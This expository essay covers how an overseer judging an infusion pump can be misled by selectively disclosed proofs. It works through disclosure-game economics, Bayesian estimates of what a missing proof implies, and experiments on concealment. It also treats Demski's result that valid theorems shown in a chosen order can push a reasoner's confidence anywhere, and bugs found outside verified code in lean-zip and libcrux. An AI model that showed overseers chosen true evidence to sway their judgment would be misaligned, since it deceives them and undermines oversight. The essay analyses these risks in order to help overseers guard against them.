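Honest manufacturers without a proof can say that they have none, but so can manufacturers who are hiding one. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unraveling fails when the buyer is unsure how much evidence the seller has and the seller can't prove that she has no more. A presenter can demonstrate that she has a proof by showing it, but she can't demonstrate that she has none, and no proof checker can confirm that she tried to prove a property and failed.

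In the same paper's model, some sellers are honest and always reveal everything, so buyers discount their reports less. Strategic sellers therefore have a reason to imitate them by including some evidence that looks unfavorable. The manufacturer of the flawed pump might volunteer that the pause alert sometimes sounds two seconds late. An overseer impressed by her candor may then worry less about the missing proof that the pump stops when the line is blocked.

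### How much should a missing proof lower her confidence?

With a few assumptions, the overseer can calculate how much a property's omission should change her belief that it holds. Suppose she initially thinks it 80% likely that the pump never gives a bolus while an alarm is sounding. Suppose also that the presenter tries to prove every property, shows every proof she finds, and has methods that succeed for 60% of the true properties of this kind.

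In 100 cases like this, the property is true in 80, and the presenter proves it in 48 of those. That leaves 32 cases in which the property is true but the presenter has no proof, and 20 in which it is false. The overseer sees no proof in 52 cases, and the property is true in 32 of them, so her confidence should fall from 80% to about 62%.

Now suppose that the presenter's methods succeed for 95% of true properties. She proves 76 of the 80, so the overseer sees no proof in only 24 cases, and in 20 of those the property is false. Her confidence should fall to about 17%. In general, if she starts with confidence *b* and the presenter proves a fraction *r* of true properties, her confidence after seeing no proof should be *b*(1 − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *b*). Starting from 80%, this gives:

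| Share of true properties that the presenter proves | Overseer's confidence when she sees no proof |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 4% |

The first row covers true properties that no available method can prove. A presenter has no proof of these whether the pump is good or bad, so the overseer should ignore the missing proof. For example, the lack of a formal proof is no evidence that a pump fails to meet the FDA requirements that Kim and colleagues couldn't formalise.

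The lower rows show that a missing proof becomes stronger evidence against the property as provers improve. If most true properties are too hard to prove, an overseer can reasonably give little weight to a missing proof. If her supplier then buys a much better prover and the proof is still missing, she should start to worry, even though the pump and the file have not changed. Her initial confidence also matters. If she was 99% confident in the property, a missing proof from a presenter who proves 95% of true properties should lower her confidence only to about 83%.

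The overseer must use the tool's success rate on properties like the missing one. A tool that proves 95% of all true properties might prove only 20% of the true ones about the timing of alarms, and then the overseer's confidence in a missing property of that kind should fall only from 80% to 76%. This is a reason for caution about AI systems' results in mathematics. Even if a system solves nearly every problem in a mathematics contest, the overseer can't use that score to choose a row of the table, because contest problems are chosen to have solutions of reasonable length. A proof about a pump may require the system to find a fact that stays true through every step of 100,000 lines of code, and nobody knows beforehand that the property is true.

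A gap is strong evidence against a property only if the presenter also tried to prove it. If she attempts only half of the properties, chosen without regard to which are true, then even with a 95% success rate she proves fewer than half of the true ones, and a gap lowers the overseer's confidence only to about 68%. That confidence should fall further if she skips properties because she suspects they are false. So the overseer needs to know how good the presenter's prover is and what the presenter used it on. An overseer who has the pump's code and the same prover can avoid some of this guesswork by trying to prove the property herself.

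Several missing properties can be much worse than one, or hardly worse. Suppose the overseer initially thought each of three missing properties was 80% likely to hold, independently of the others, and the presenter tried to prove all three. If her methods prove 60% of true properties, the overseer should now think it about 23% likely that all three hold. If they prove 95%, that falls to less than 1%. But the gaps may share an innocent explanation. If all three properties concern the alarm, and the engineers ran out of time to model it, the second and third gaps add little to what the overseer learned from the first.

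### Approval decisions and vague proofs

In the five-level example, the hospital pays a bit more for each increase in expected accuracy, so every manufacturer with an above-average pump gains by disclosing its accuracy. A regulator often makes a yes-or-no decision instead. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) keeps Milgrom's model essentially the same, except that the buyer has a limited number of possible actions. The seller can then sometimes withhold information that she would have had to disclose in Milgrom's model.

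Suppose the hospital pays a fixed price and buys any pump it expects to be at least level 3. It expects a pump it knows nothing about to be exactly level 3, so it buys from manufacturers that disclose nothing. The manufacturer of a level 5 pump could prove its level, but doing so would not increase her sales. If nobody discloses anything, the hospital has no reason to take silence as a sign of a low level, and it buys pumps of levels 1 and 2 along with the rest.

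A stricter standard may not solve the problem. If the hospital requires an expected level of at least 4, the manufacturers of level 3, 4 and 5 pumps can all submit the same proof that their pump is "at least level 3". Pumps with this proof are level 4 on average, so the hospital buys all of them, including the level 3 pumps it would reject if it knew their level. The manufacturers of the better pumps have no reason to provide a more precise proof because they already make the sale.

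The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example got a similar result, but he had to commit to an investigation before he knew whether the defendant was guilty. The pump manufacturers know the truth before they decide what to show. *Withholding Verifiable Information* identifies conditions under which a seller in their position does as well as if she could have committed in advance.

Another stable outcome is better for the hospital. If manufacturers expect it to read "at least level 3" as exactly level 3, those with level 4 and 5 pumps will prove at least level 4, and the hospital can safely reject everyone else. The hospital therefore benefits from making clear that it will interpret vague proofs this way.

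### Properties the overseer has never thought of

So far, the overseer has known which properties are missing, but she may never have thought of some of them. Suppose that the pump repeats an hour's worth of doses when the clocks go back, and that the hospital's committee has never considered how a clock change affects a pump. The committee assigns no probability to this fault, not even a low one. Nobody on it notices that the file contains no proof about clock changes, so the committee concludes nothing from the omission.

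Economists distinguish *unawareness*, which is never having thought of a question, from uncertainty, which is having the question in mind but not knowing the answer. In Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's theory of games where some players are unaware of some possibilities, unraveling can fail. For example, a seller can keep quiet about a bad feature without losing anything if the buyer has never thought of that feature.

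Extreme skepticism doesn't help here, because the overseer can only be skeptical about an omission she notices. The presenter also has a reason to avoid the whole subject. She may have a valid proof that the pump's log always records the correct time, but showing it could prompt someone on the committee to ask about clock changes. The presenter may therefore omit a proof of a true property because a related property is false.

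The overseer can still recognize that she has probably missed something. If hospitals have often discovered kinds of faults that nobody had listed, she should allow for another, and be less confident in the pump as a whole than in the properties on her list. But she still won't know which question to ask, so she needs help from someone else, such as another manufacturer or an engineer who has investigated pump failures.

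### Are people skeptical enough?

People tend to be too trusting even when they know exactly what a presenter could have disclosed. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unraveling argument in a laboratory game in which a sender with private information decides whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what senders withheld. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

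*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports that field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades also found more concealment than the theory predicts. The paper's own experiment is closer to the situation of an overseer reading a file of proofs, because some senders had far more evidence than they could show.

The participants were 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. In each of 30 rounds, the computer picked a red urn or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both contained balls marked A, B, C or D, but 45% of the balls in the red urn were As, compared with 10% in the yellow urn, and these percentages were reversed for Ds. The sender saw the color of the urn and a random sample of balls from it, and chose which of the balls to show. The receiver then stated how likely she thought it was that the urn was red.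 Senders earned more the higher the receiver's estimate was, while receivers did best by stating their true beliefs. Depending on the session, senders could show up to one ball or up to three. Their sample contained either exactly that many balls, or 10, or 50. Receivers knew both the limit and the sample size.

When senders had no more balls than they could show, they showed only about two-thirds of them. When they had 10 or 50 to choose from, they showed nearly as many as the rules allowed and mostly picked the best ones. Most senders therefore stopped leaving space unused once they had enough good evidence to fill it. A presenter with hundreds of true theorems can likewise fill any file of reasonable length without leaving an obvious gap.

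Receivers partly understood this. When a sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers on average put the chance that the urn was red at 82%, which is what Bayes's rule gives for a ball drawn at random. When a sender had picked the A from 50 balls, receivers' average estimate was 64%. A sample of 50 balls from the yellow urn almost always includes an A, so if every sender had shown an A whenever she had one, the correct estimate would have been about 50%.

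Not every sender did that, so Farina and colleagues also compared receivers' estimates with the best response to what senders actually did. When the sample grew from the smallest size to 50 balls, receivers lowered their estimates for messages of the same quality by about two-thirds as much as they should have. When senders could have shown all their balls but showed none, receivers' estimates were 10 percentage points too high if the limit was one ball and 15 points too high if it was three. When senders showed as many balls as they could from a sample of 10 or 50, the estimates were 5 to 12 points too high. So receivers made errors of roughly similar size about missing and selected evidence, but they encountered selected evidence far more often.

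The researchers could explain this pattern by assuming that some receivers make the correct inference, while others take what they see at face value and conclude nothing from silence. An overseer might make the same two mistakes, treating the seven proofs as a fair sample and failing to lower her confidence in the three properties that the file doesn't cover.

Some senders made silence more informative than the theory predicts. A minority showed their best balls when the urn was red but not when it was yellow, even though this cost them money. Farina and colleagues call them "deception-averse" because they apparently didn't want to mislead anyone with true evidence. They made up 17% of senders in the group that could show up to three balls out of 50. Partly because of people like these, forcing everyone to disclose might help less than expected. The researchers simulated mandatory disclosure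 for the group in which each sender had a single ball. The correlation between the urn's true color and the receiver's estimate stayed at 0.32 if receivers behaved as before, and rose to 0.34 if they also interpreted the balls better on average.

In some respects, an overseer has a harder job than these receivers. The receivers knew how many balls the sender had, and after every round they saw the color of the urn and all the balls the sender could have shown. A regulator who approves a pump may not find out for years whether she was right, and she may never see the proofs the manufacturer left out. But regulators are professionals with engineers to advise them, and they may be more suspicious of manufacturers than students are of one another.

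A file of proofs also covers many properties at once, so what a presenter discloses about one of them could affect what the overseer concludes about the others. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment that compared senders who could disclose one attribute of something with senders who could disclose two. Senders with two attributes disclosed more unfavorable information. They expected receivers to become more skeptical about an attribute they left out, particularly if they disclosed only the other one. But receivers didn't, because they failed to see that a sender who discloses one attribute has probably also thought about whether to disclose the other.

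## Can the order of true theorems sway a careful reasoner?

A regulator who has a pump's code, but hasn't worked out everything that follows from it, can still learn from theorems about that code. Someone who chooses which theorem she sees next might therefore be able to steer her beliefs. From 2016 on, Abram Demski and several colleagues studied this kind of steering for a reasoner who keeps consistent probabilities and updates them by Bayes's rule. They found that a manipulator who shows her only valid proofs can push her confidence in an undecided statement to almost any level. A reasoner can protect herself, but every known method has a drawback.

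Once such a reasoner has seen every theorem in a finite set, her probabilities are the same whatever order she saw them in. But arithmetic has infinitely many theorems, and at any moment she has seen only finitely many, so whoever sets the order decides which ones she has seen.

### How to halve a reasoner's odds

Demski (2016), in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, calls a reasoner "trollable" if someone can manipulate her by choosing which proofs to reveal. The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, uses the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Statements of arithmetic can also describe software, such as "this software never gives a bolus while an alarm is sounding", because logicians can encode a program and its runs as numbers.

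The argument makes three assumptions about the reasoner's beliefs:

- They are *computable*, meaning that a program could work out the probability she gives to any sentence.
- They are *propositionally consistent*, meaning that they obey the rules of probability for "and", "or", "not" and "if". For example, her probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. She may miss any logical connection that depends on more than these words.
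- They never give a theorem a probability of zero.

When she sees a proof, she updates on the theorem by Bayes's rule.

The first step is to show that, for any sentence *x* she is unsure about, there is a theorem *y* whose probability given *x*, P(*y* | *x*), she puts at no more than 1/2.

This follows from a classic result about the limits of programs. Call a sentence *refutable* if its negation is a theorem. No program that always gives an answer can output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence, even if it may output either answer for sentences that are neither. Suppose such a program existed. We could then construct a sentence *s* that amounts to "the program outputs 'no' for *s*". If the program outputs "no", a record of its run proves *s*, so it should have output "yes". If it outputs "yes", the record refutes *s*, so it should have output "no".

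If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given *x*, every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing the reasoner's probabilities and comparing them with 1/2. Since no program can do that, at least one theorem *y* has a probability of 1/2 or less.

The manipulator finds such a *y* and shows the reasoner a proof of "*x* implies *y*". This implication is a theorem because *y* is a theorem, and a theorem follows from any assumption. The reasoner now rules out every case in which *x* is true and *y* is false. Those cases made up at least half of her probability for *x*. She rules out none of the cases in which *x* is false, because the implication holds in all of them. So her odds on *x* fall by at least half.

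Suppose she starts at 50% and the odds fall by exactly half. Out of 100 equally likely cases, *x* is true in 50, and *y* is true in 25 of those. The proof rules out the other 25, which leaves *x* true in 25 of 75 cases, or 1/3. Her new beliefs still meet the three assumptions, so there is another theorem the manipulator can use in the same way. The probability falls to 1/5, then 1/9, then 1/17, and after five theorems it is 1/33, or about 3%. If any theorem more than halves the odds, the final probability is even lower.

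To raise the reasoner's confidence in *x* instead, the manipulator picks a refutable sentence *c* that she thinks is at least 50% likely if *x* is false, and proves "*c* implies *x*", which is a theorem because *c* is refutable. Learning it eliminates at least half the probability she gave to *x* being false, so her odds on *x* at least double. Five such theorems take her from 50% to at least 32/33, or about 97%.

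For the regulator with the flawed pump, *x* could be the claim that the software never gives a bolus while an alarm is sounding. The claim is false, but if her beliefs meet the three assumptions, five valid proofs could make her about 97% sure of it, and a proof checker would accept all five.

### What the manipulator leaves out

A careful reasoner can sensibly lose confidence in a statement after learning what it implies. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem proved with the axiom of choice, which says that a ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this absurd may come to doubt the axiom.

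The manipulator's version is misleading because *y* is provable without *x*, and the manipulator leaves out that stronger theorem. Suppose the reasoner thinks *y* is 50% likely whether or not *x* is true. A proof of "*x* implies *y*" lowers her probability for *x* from 50% to 33%, but a proof of *y* would then return it to 50%.

A reader of Demski's post asked whether it would help to follow every proof of "*x* implies *y*" with a proof of "not-*x* implies *y*". Together these prove *y*, so in the example the pair would leave the reasoner at 50%. But if she thinks *y* is more likely when *x* is false than when it is true, the pair will still lower her confidence in *x*. The reader therefore asked what conditions would at least keep the probability within some range.

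A manipulator can also alternate between the two moves. If arithmetic neither proves nor refutes *x*, she may be able to keep the reasoner's probability for *x* swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. Otherwise, the swings stop if someone proves or refutes *x*, but until then she can make the reasoner as wrong as she likes.

Demski had hoped that a reasoner could avoid this by updating on "someone can prove *t*" instead of on *t*, but the halving argument still works under two conditions. First, the reasoner must believe that every provable sentence is true. She can then be no more confident in *x* than in its not being refutable, so the manipulator can lower her confidence in *x* by lowering her confidence that *x* is not refutable. Second, to raise her confidence in *x*, the manipulator needs her to give some probability to *x* being provable.

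### Why predicting the manipulator doesn't help

A colleague told Demski that the real mistake is to ignore where the information comes from. A reasoner who expects a run of theorems against *x* has little reason to change her mind when she sees them, like the juror who knows he has heard only the prosecution. Demski agreed that this was worth pursuing but hadn't found a good way to model it.

The simplest test is to give the reasoner a very good model of which theorem comes next. Suppose the manipulator works through a list of all theorems, *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, and proves "*x* implies *y*" for each, without seeking out theorems that the reasoner finds doubtful. The reasoner may know exactly how she makes the list and have far more computing power than she does.

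Each proof multiplies the reasoner's odds on *x* by the probability that she gave to the new implication, assuming *x*. If she predicts well, that probability is close to 1. Even infinitely many of these multiplications won't take the odds to zero if the probabilities approach 1 fast enough. For example, the product 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × … never falls below 0.89.

In May 2016 Demski showed that no reasoner of this kind can predict that well. One way to see why starts with the product of the first *n* numbers, which is the probability she gives, assuming *x*, to the first *n* theorems all being true. Suppose the product fell toward 10% and never went below it. At some point it would be under 20%. If she assumed *x* and the theorems up to that point, she would have to give every other theorem a probability above 1/2, and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. A program could then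 use her beliefs to separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any other positive limit, so the product goes to zero, and so do her odds on *x*.

A reasoner has one defense, which is to prove each theorem before the manipulator shows it to her, so that she learns nothing from being shown it. This keeps her safe provided that the manipulator can't influence the order in which she looks for proofs.

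But then the outcome depends on her own order. Demski says this is the main concern, more than an outside manipulator. A mathematician who happens to find her theorems in an unlucky order could mislead herself just as badly. In the fixed-list version, the "manipulator" needs no bad intentions and could be a simple program that lists consequences of *x* one after another.

### Eisenstat's untrollable reasoner

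In January 2018 Sam Eisenstat found a way for a Bayesian reasoner to avoid this fate. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes the construction.

It starts by assigning each sentence a fixed positive chance of being drawn, with the chances adding up to 1. The reasoner imagines that nature draws one sentence after another, skipping any that contradicts earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". Her probability for *x* is the chance that *x* is eventually drawn and not skipped.

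Demski had used this kind of sampling before. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which the reasoner learns things. When she sees her third proof, she updates on "the third sentence in the sequence is *t*", not merely on "*t* is true". This is a simple case of the distinction between a fact and the fact that someone showed it to you.

The next draw protects the reasoner, because if the implications she has seen haven't settled *x*, the next sentence could be *x* itself. If *x* has a 1% chance of coming up in a draw, her probability for *x* can't fall below 1%. Its negation could also come up next, so if that has a 1% chance too, her probability for *x* can't rise above 99%. These limits hold however many implications she has seen, and in whatever order.

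A small example shows the difference. Suppose she can draw only twelve sentences, all equally likely: *x*, five other sentences, and the negations of all six. (The implications have such a small chance of coming up that she can ignore them.) The manipulator proves that *x* implies the first of the five sentences. The reasoner then considers which of the four relevant sentences she will draw first:

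- If it is *x*, then *x* is true.
- If it is not-*x*, then *x* is false.
- If it is not-*y*, then *x* is also false, because *x* implies *y*.
- If it is *y*, then *x* and not-*x* are still equally likely.

Her probability for *x* is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The table shows the calculation for all five implications and compares her with a reasoner who updates only on the theorems and treats the five sentences as independent coin flips.

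| Implications shown | Updating on the theorems alone | Eisenstat's reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 2 | 20% | 29% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 4 | 6% | 19% |
| 5 | 3% | 16% |

Eisenstat's reasoner still loses confidence in *x*, even though the implications are no evidence against it. But in this example her confidence cannot fall below 1/12 (about 8%) until she has seen enough to settle the question.

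Eisenstat also proved that the reasoner's probabilities converge to limits that depend only on which sentences she eventually sees, not on their order. Roughly, she is nearly certain to draw *x* or its negation before she draws anything outside some large finite collection of sentences. Only finitely many logical relations hold among those sentences, so at some point she has seen every one that she ever will. After that, further theorems can hardly affect her confidence in *x*.

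The limits are weak for most sentences. Each sentence has a fixed chance of coming up, and these chances add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more. One reader of an illustrated version of the proof pointed out that, whatever range of swings one considers unacceptable, the limits rule it out for only finitely many sentences. A claim about a particular pump has to include the pump's code, so it is extremely long. If the fixed chances favor short sentences, the claim's chance of coming up is tiny, and the limits would allow almost any swing.

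Demski later called this prior "dumb". The reasoner believes that sentences always come from the same fixed distribution, and nothing she sees can change her mind. If someone shows her a hundred theorems in alphabetical order, she becomes no more confident that the next will continue the pattern. If every theorem she sees counts against *x*, she doesn't suspect that anyone is choosing them. She is like the overseer who always assumes that the manufacturer drew the pump properties from a hat, except that her beliefs about the draw limit how far any one list can move her.

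### Can she learn how the speaker chooses?

The obvious improvement is a reasoner who keeps Eisenstat's protection but can also learn patterns. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (February 2018) attempts this with a pool of small programs, each of which accepts or rejects strings of sentences within a time limit. The reasoner drops any program that rejects what she has already seen, and uses the rest to judge what could come next. The hope is that she eventually learns every rule that the true theorems follow and a program can check quickly enough.

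The post presents these properties under the heading "handwaving", and an update describes a problem. One useful rule can eventually reject both a sentence and its negation. The reasoner then comes to expect that the rule will fail someday, even though it has held so far.

Two years later, Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), argued that there is a more basic obstacle. A listener hears a speaker make one claim after another. Demski argues that a Bayesian listener can't have all four of these features:

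- *Rich hypotheses*: for any set of sentences that a program could list, she gives some probability to the speaker listing exactly that set.
- *Trust*: if the speaker claims something, she is certain that it is true.
- *Minimal consistency*: her probabilities for a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- *Computable beliefs*: a program could work out her probabilities.

Suppose the speaker is listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic one by one. The listener's hypotheses are rich, so she gives this possibility some probability from the start. As the speaker keeps producing theorems, her confidence can rise above 50%. From then on, she must think the speaker is more than 50% likely to eventually claim any given theorem. Since she trusts the speaker, she must also think each theorem is more than 50% likely to be true. By minimal consistency, she gives every refutable sentence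 less than 50%. If her beliefs were computable, a program could again use them to separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. So her beliefs can't be computable.

This is a problem for the standard advice about selected evidence, which requires a model of how the speaker chooses. In Demski's example, the speaker follows a simple rule, and each next claim may be easy to predict. But the speaker's rule has consequences far beyond what the listener can compute, and to follow Bayes's rule she would have to believe them all immediately.

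One commenter asked why the listener couldn't be wrong about which sentences are theorems. She might think the speaker is listing the theorems of arithmetic but will probably deny *T*, which is a theorem. The reply was that her hypothesis is a specific program that does eventually print *T*. If she gives the program more than 50% probability, the rules of probability require her to give less than 50% to its printing anything incompatible with *T*.

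The commenter then argued that honesty and selection have little to do with the result. On this view, the listener is asked to work out now everything that a program will ever print, which is impossible, and she would face that demand whether or not the speaker was honest. Demski partly agreed, and said that the argument would be better framed as a negative result about giving Eisenstat's prior a richer ability to learn. But he maintained that a Bayesian can't escape by saying that she believes a hypothesis and hasn't yet worked out what it implies, because in Bayesian terms all of a hypothesis's implications hold immediately.

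Another commenter proposed giving up perfect trust and letting the listener hold partial hypotheses, which make predictions about only some things. She could learn that the speaker's answers are correct once she has heard them, and separately learn to predict what he will say, but she couldn't combine the two and draw every conclusion. Demski found this a promising approximation but a large departure from the usual treatment, because such a listener can't even consider the possibility that the speaker is perfectly honest.

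The second commenter's proposal seems the better guide for an actual overseer, who doesn't need to consider every rule a program could follow. In the pump example she considered two, a random draw and the presenter's pick, and could calculate with both. Demski's result shows that no computable method of this kind covers every possible speaker, but it doesn't show that she can't account for selection at all.

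A 2023 reply, *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, gives an example that it presents as practical. A reader faces two camps of news sources, each trying to persuade her, and doesn't know how reliable any source is. If either camp persuades her, she will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's not. This is a real difficulty for newspaper readers, but it matters less for proofs, because an overseer can check a theorem without deciding whether to believe the person who supplied it.

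### What logical induction guarantees

One could also give up the idea that learning a theorem has to be a Bayesian update. Demski had assumed it should be one, because a reasoner who plans ahead ought to approve of how her later self will respond to a proof, and would otherwise want to change herself. But in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, written in June 2016, soon after the trolling result, he concluded that he had confused two kinds of approval. A reasoner can trust her later self's judgment, meaning that she would adopt her later self's probabilities if she knew them, without being able to predict them. Only a reasoner who could predict them exactly would have to update by Bayes's rule.

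*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a method that treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, rather than relying on Bayesian updating. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 40% means anyone can buy or sell a share for 40 cents. Each day a separate process may prove more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. She is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a program can carry out in reasonable (polynomial) time can make unlimited profits from her while risking only a limited amount.

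Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets this standard. For any one trader, one can find prices at which trading would gain that trader nothing. The algorithm combines a growing number of traders into a single "supertrader" and each day sets prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain.

Nobody can keep such a reasoner's beliefs swinging forever. Suppose a manipulator chose theorems so that the price of *x* repeatedly fell below 40 cents and rose above 60. A trader could buy one share each time it fell and sell it each time it rose. He would make at least 20 cents a cycle and never have more than about 40 cents at risk, so over infinitely many cycles his profits would have no limit, which a logical inductor can't allow. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of prices, so the price of *x* must eventually settle under any order of theorems that a program could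 produce.

In the long run, the reasoner's probabilities also approach logically consistent values: theorems get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and no sentence is more probable than one it implies. Sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted end up strictly between 0 and 1, so a manipulator can't make her certain of any of them in the long run. Unlike Eisenstat's reasoner, she also learns patterns. If nobody has a quick way to find distant digits of pi, she comes to give about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7. She can often recognize which of a family of sentences are true long before anyone proves them.

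Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties they would like a reasoner to have, and their algorithm satisfies the first 12. One it can't satisfy is that a reasoner's confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as she sees more and more examples of it, and eventually all of them. No computable method that is consistent in the long run can satisfy it. This limit matters for safety properties, which are general claims such as "the flow never exceeds the maximum rate".

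Garrabrant and colleagues say that all of these guarantees hold only in the limit, or asymptotically with poor bounds on how long convergence takes. If a logical inductor's prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days can't give any trader unlimited profits. The trading argument rules out infinitely many swings between 40 and 60 cents but allows a thousand. So an overseer who must decide on a particular date has no assurance that her probabilities will be sensible by then. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and its creators call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

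### How far the results reach

No actual regulator has beliefs like those in Garrabrant's argument. People don't assign a probability to every sentence of arithmetic, and the probabilities they do assign often conflict. They also react to things the reasoner in the argument ignores. If a manufacturer proved only that the pump is safe provided that some obscure equation has a solution, an engineer might become less confident in the pump, while the idealised reasoner would become more confident.

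The argument also doesn't limit how much work the manipulator has to do. If she knows the reasoner's probabilities, she can search through the theorems until she finds one that halves the odds. The search will always succeed, but it might take impractically long. If she works through a fixed list instead, she doesn't need to know the reasoner's beliefs, but the argument gives no limit on how many theorems it takes. Demski hoped for a reasoner whom only a manipulator with more computing power could mislead, though he thought such a reasoner was unlikely to exist.

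The evidence is also uneven. Garrabrant and colleagues prove their results in a detailed technical paper, but most of the rest comes from forum posts. The halving argument is short enough for a reader to check and has no obvious flaw. The 2020 result is less secure. Demski labels it "Theorem(/Conjecture)", and critics found its most important assumption, about rich hypotheses, the least natural.

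The most dramatic conclusion, that a reasoner's confidence may never settle, applies only to sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Many questions about a pump can be settled. If its software can give a bolus while an alarm is sounding, one recorded run is enough to show it. But such a run has to turn up before the regulator decides, and until it does, Garrabrant's argument doesn't rule out a manipulator raising her confidence in the false property.

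## What has failed in software whose published proofs were correct?

A presenter who picks theorems in order to mislead people is the worst case. Engineers who publish proofs about real software more often leave things out because proofs are expensive or because nobody thought to ask. Their software can still fail in ways that the proofs never covered. Such failures fall into four kinds:

| Kind of failure | What went wrong | How it could happen to the pump |
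|---|---|---|
| Unstated property | Engineers proved other things about the component, but never stated the property that failed | Nobody asks what the dosing software does when the clocks go back |
| Unverified component | Engineers proved nothing about the component that failed | The program that loads drug limits from the hospital's network has no theorems |
| Fault in the trusted base | Something that every proof assumes to be correct was faulty | The compiler mistranslates the check on the maximum rate |
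| Wrong specification or proof | The formal statement doesn't mean what people think, or nobody ran the checker on its proof | The formula gives the maximum rate in the wrong units |

Only unstated properties and unverified components are gaps in the list of theorems to prove, and an overseer can close them by asking for more theorems. More theorems will not protect her from a faulty compiler. If a formula has the wrong units, the property is already on the list, so somebody has to read the formula and notice the mistake.

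### A compression library that AI agents wrote and proved

By February 2026, Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had used the AI model Claude to rewrite zlib, a compression library contained in many other programs, in Lean. Lean's chief architect reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura 2026) that an AI agent did the work with minimal human guidance. The blogger kirancodes puts the number of agents at ten in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The new library, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests, and the AI then proved theorems about it.

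The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. De Moura explains that the size limit is a side effect of how the AI built the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) gives a newer version in which the user sets a maximum output size, and the theorem covers any data within that limit.

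This guarantee is valuable because losing data is about the worst thing a compression program can do. But a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, and they would save no space. So would a pair that used a private format no other program could read. The tests that lean-zip passed make both cases unlikely, but the theorem alone doesn't exclude them.

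The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed. People often decompress files from strangers, and some of those files are damaged or malicious. The theorem doesn't establish what the library does with them, or how much time or memory it uses. A reader could easily take the June presentation's summary, that the AI "proved the code correct", to cover all of this.

To look for remaining bugs, kirancodes tested lean-zip by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for errors. Kirancodes removed the theorems, the documentation and an optional link to the original C library, then gave the remaining code to a Claude agent. The agent had no information that the code had been verified, so it had no reason to give up early. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote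 48 test files based on known types of zlib vulnerabilities and used tools that detect memory errors even when a program doesn't crash.

The agent found no memory faults in the verified application code. It did find two faults elsewhere:

- A malformed archive could make lean-zip's archive parser run out of memory and crash, whereas the ordinary unzip program copes. The parser reads ZIP files and extracts their contents, and lean-zip has no theorems about it.
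- The Lean runtime, a body of C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on, could write past the end of the memory it had reserved. This fault affected every version of Lean up to that point, so other Lean programs were exposed too.

The parser was unverified, while the runtime is part of the trusted base. Lean's release notes (2026) record a runtime fix on 14 April.

The clean result for the application code is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks. Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs nobody has proved anything about, and Claude's own assessment gave much of the credit to Lean's type system. A fuzzer that looks for crashes and memory errors could also miss a decompressor that silently returned wrong data. The theorem rules out that failure for data that lean-zip compressed, so the proof and the fuzzing mostly covered different risks.

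Neither de Moura nor kirancodes explains why the parser had no theorems, and nothing suggests that anyone tried to hide the gap. De Moura lists round-trip proofs for three formats, zlib, gzip and raw DEFLATE, and doesn't claim one for archives. But this sort of gap is easy to miss. Even kirancodes, who was looking for holes in the verification, at first described the setup as giving the agent "purely the verified code", although that code included the parser.

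### The dispute over libcrux

The company Cryspen develops verification tools and cryptographic software. Its libcrux library implements ML-DSA, a new digital signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux's ML-DSA code produced different keys and signatures on different machines from the same starting value. The cause was an unverified fallback routine for processors that lack certain instructions.

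Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the security firm Symbolic Software, took this as a sign of a wider problem. His firm's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* lists five more faults in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a message counter could wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, causing the software to reuse numbers that must never repeat. In another, a verified decryption routine correctly returned an error for an invalid message, but the unverified code around it crashed instead of handling the error. The firm called this "verification theater", because code that was "formally verified" and marketed as offering "the highest level of assurance" still contained ordinary programming mistakes.

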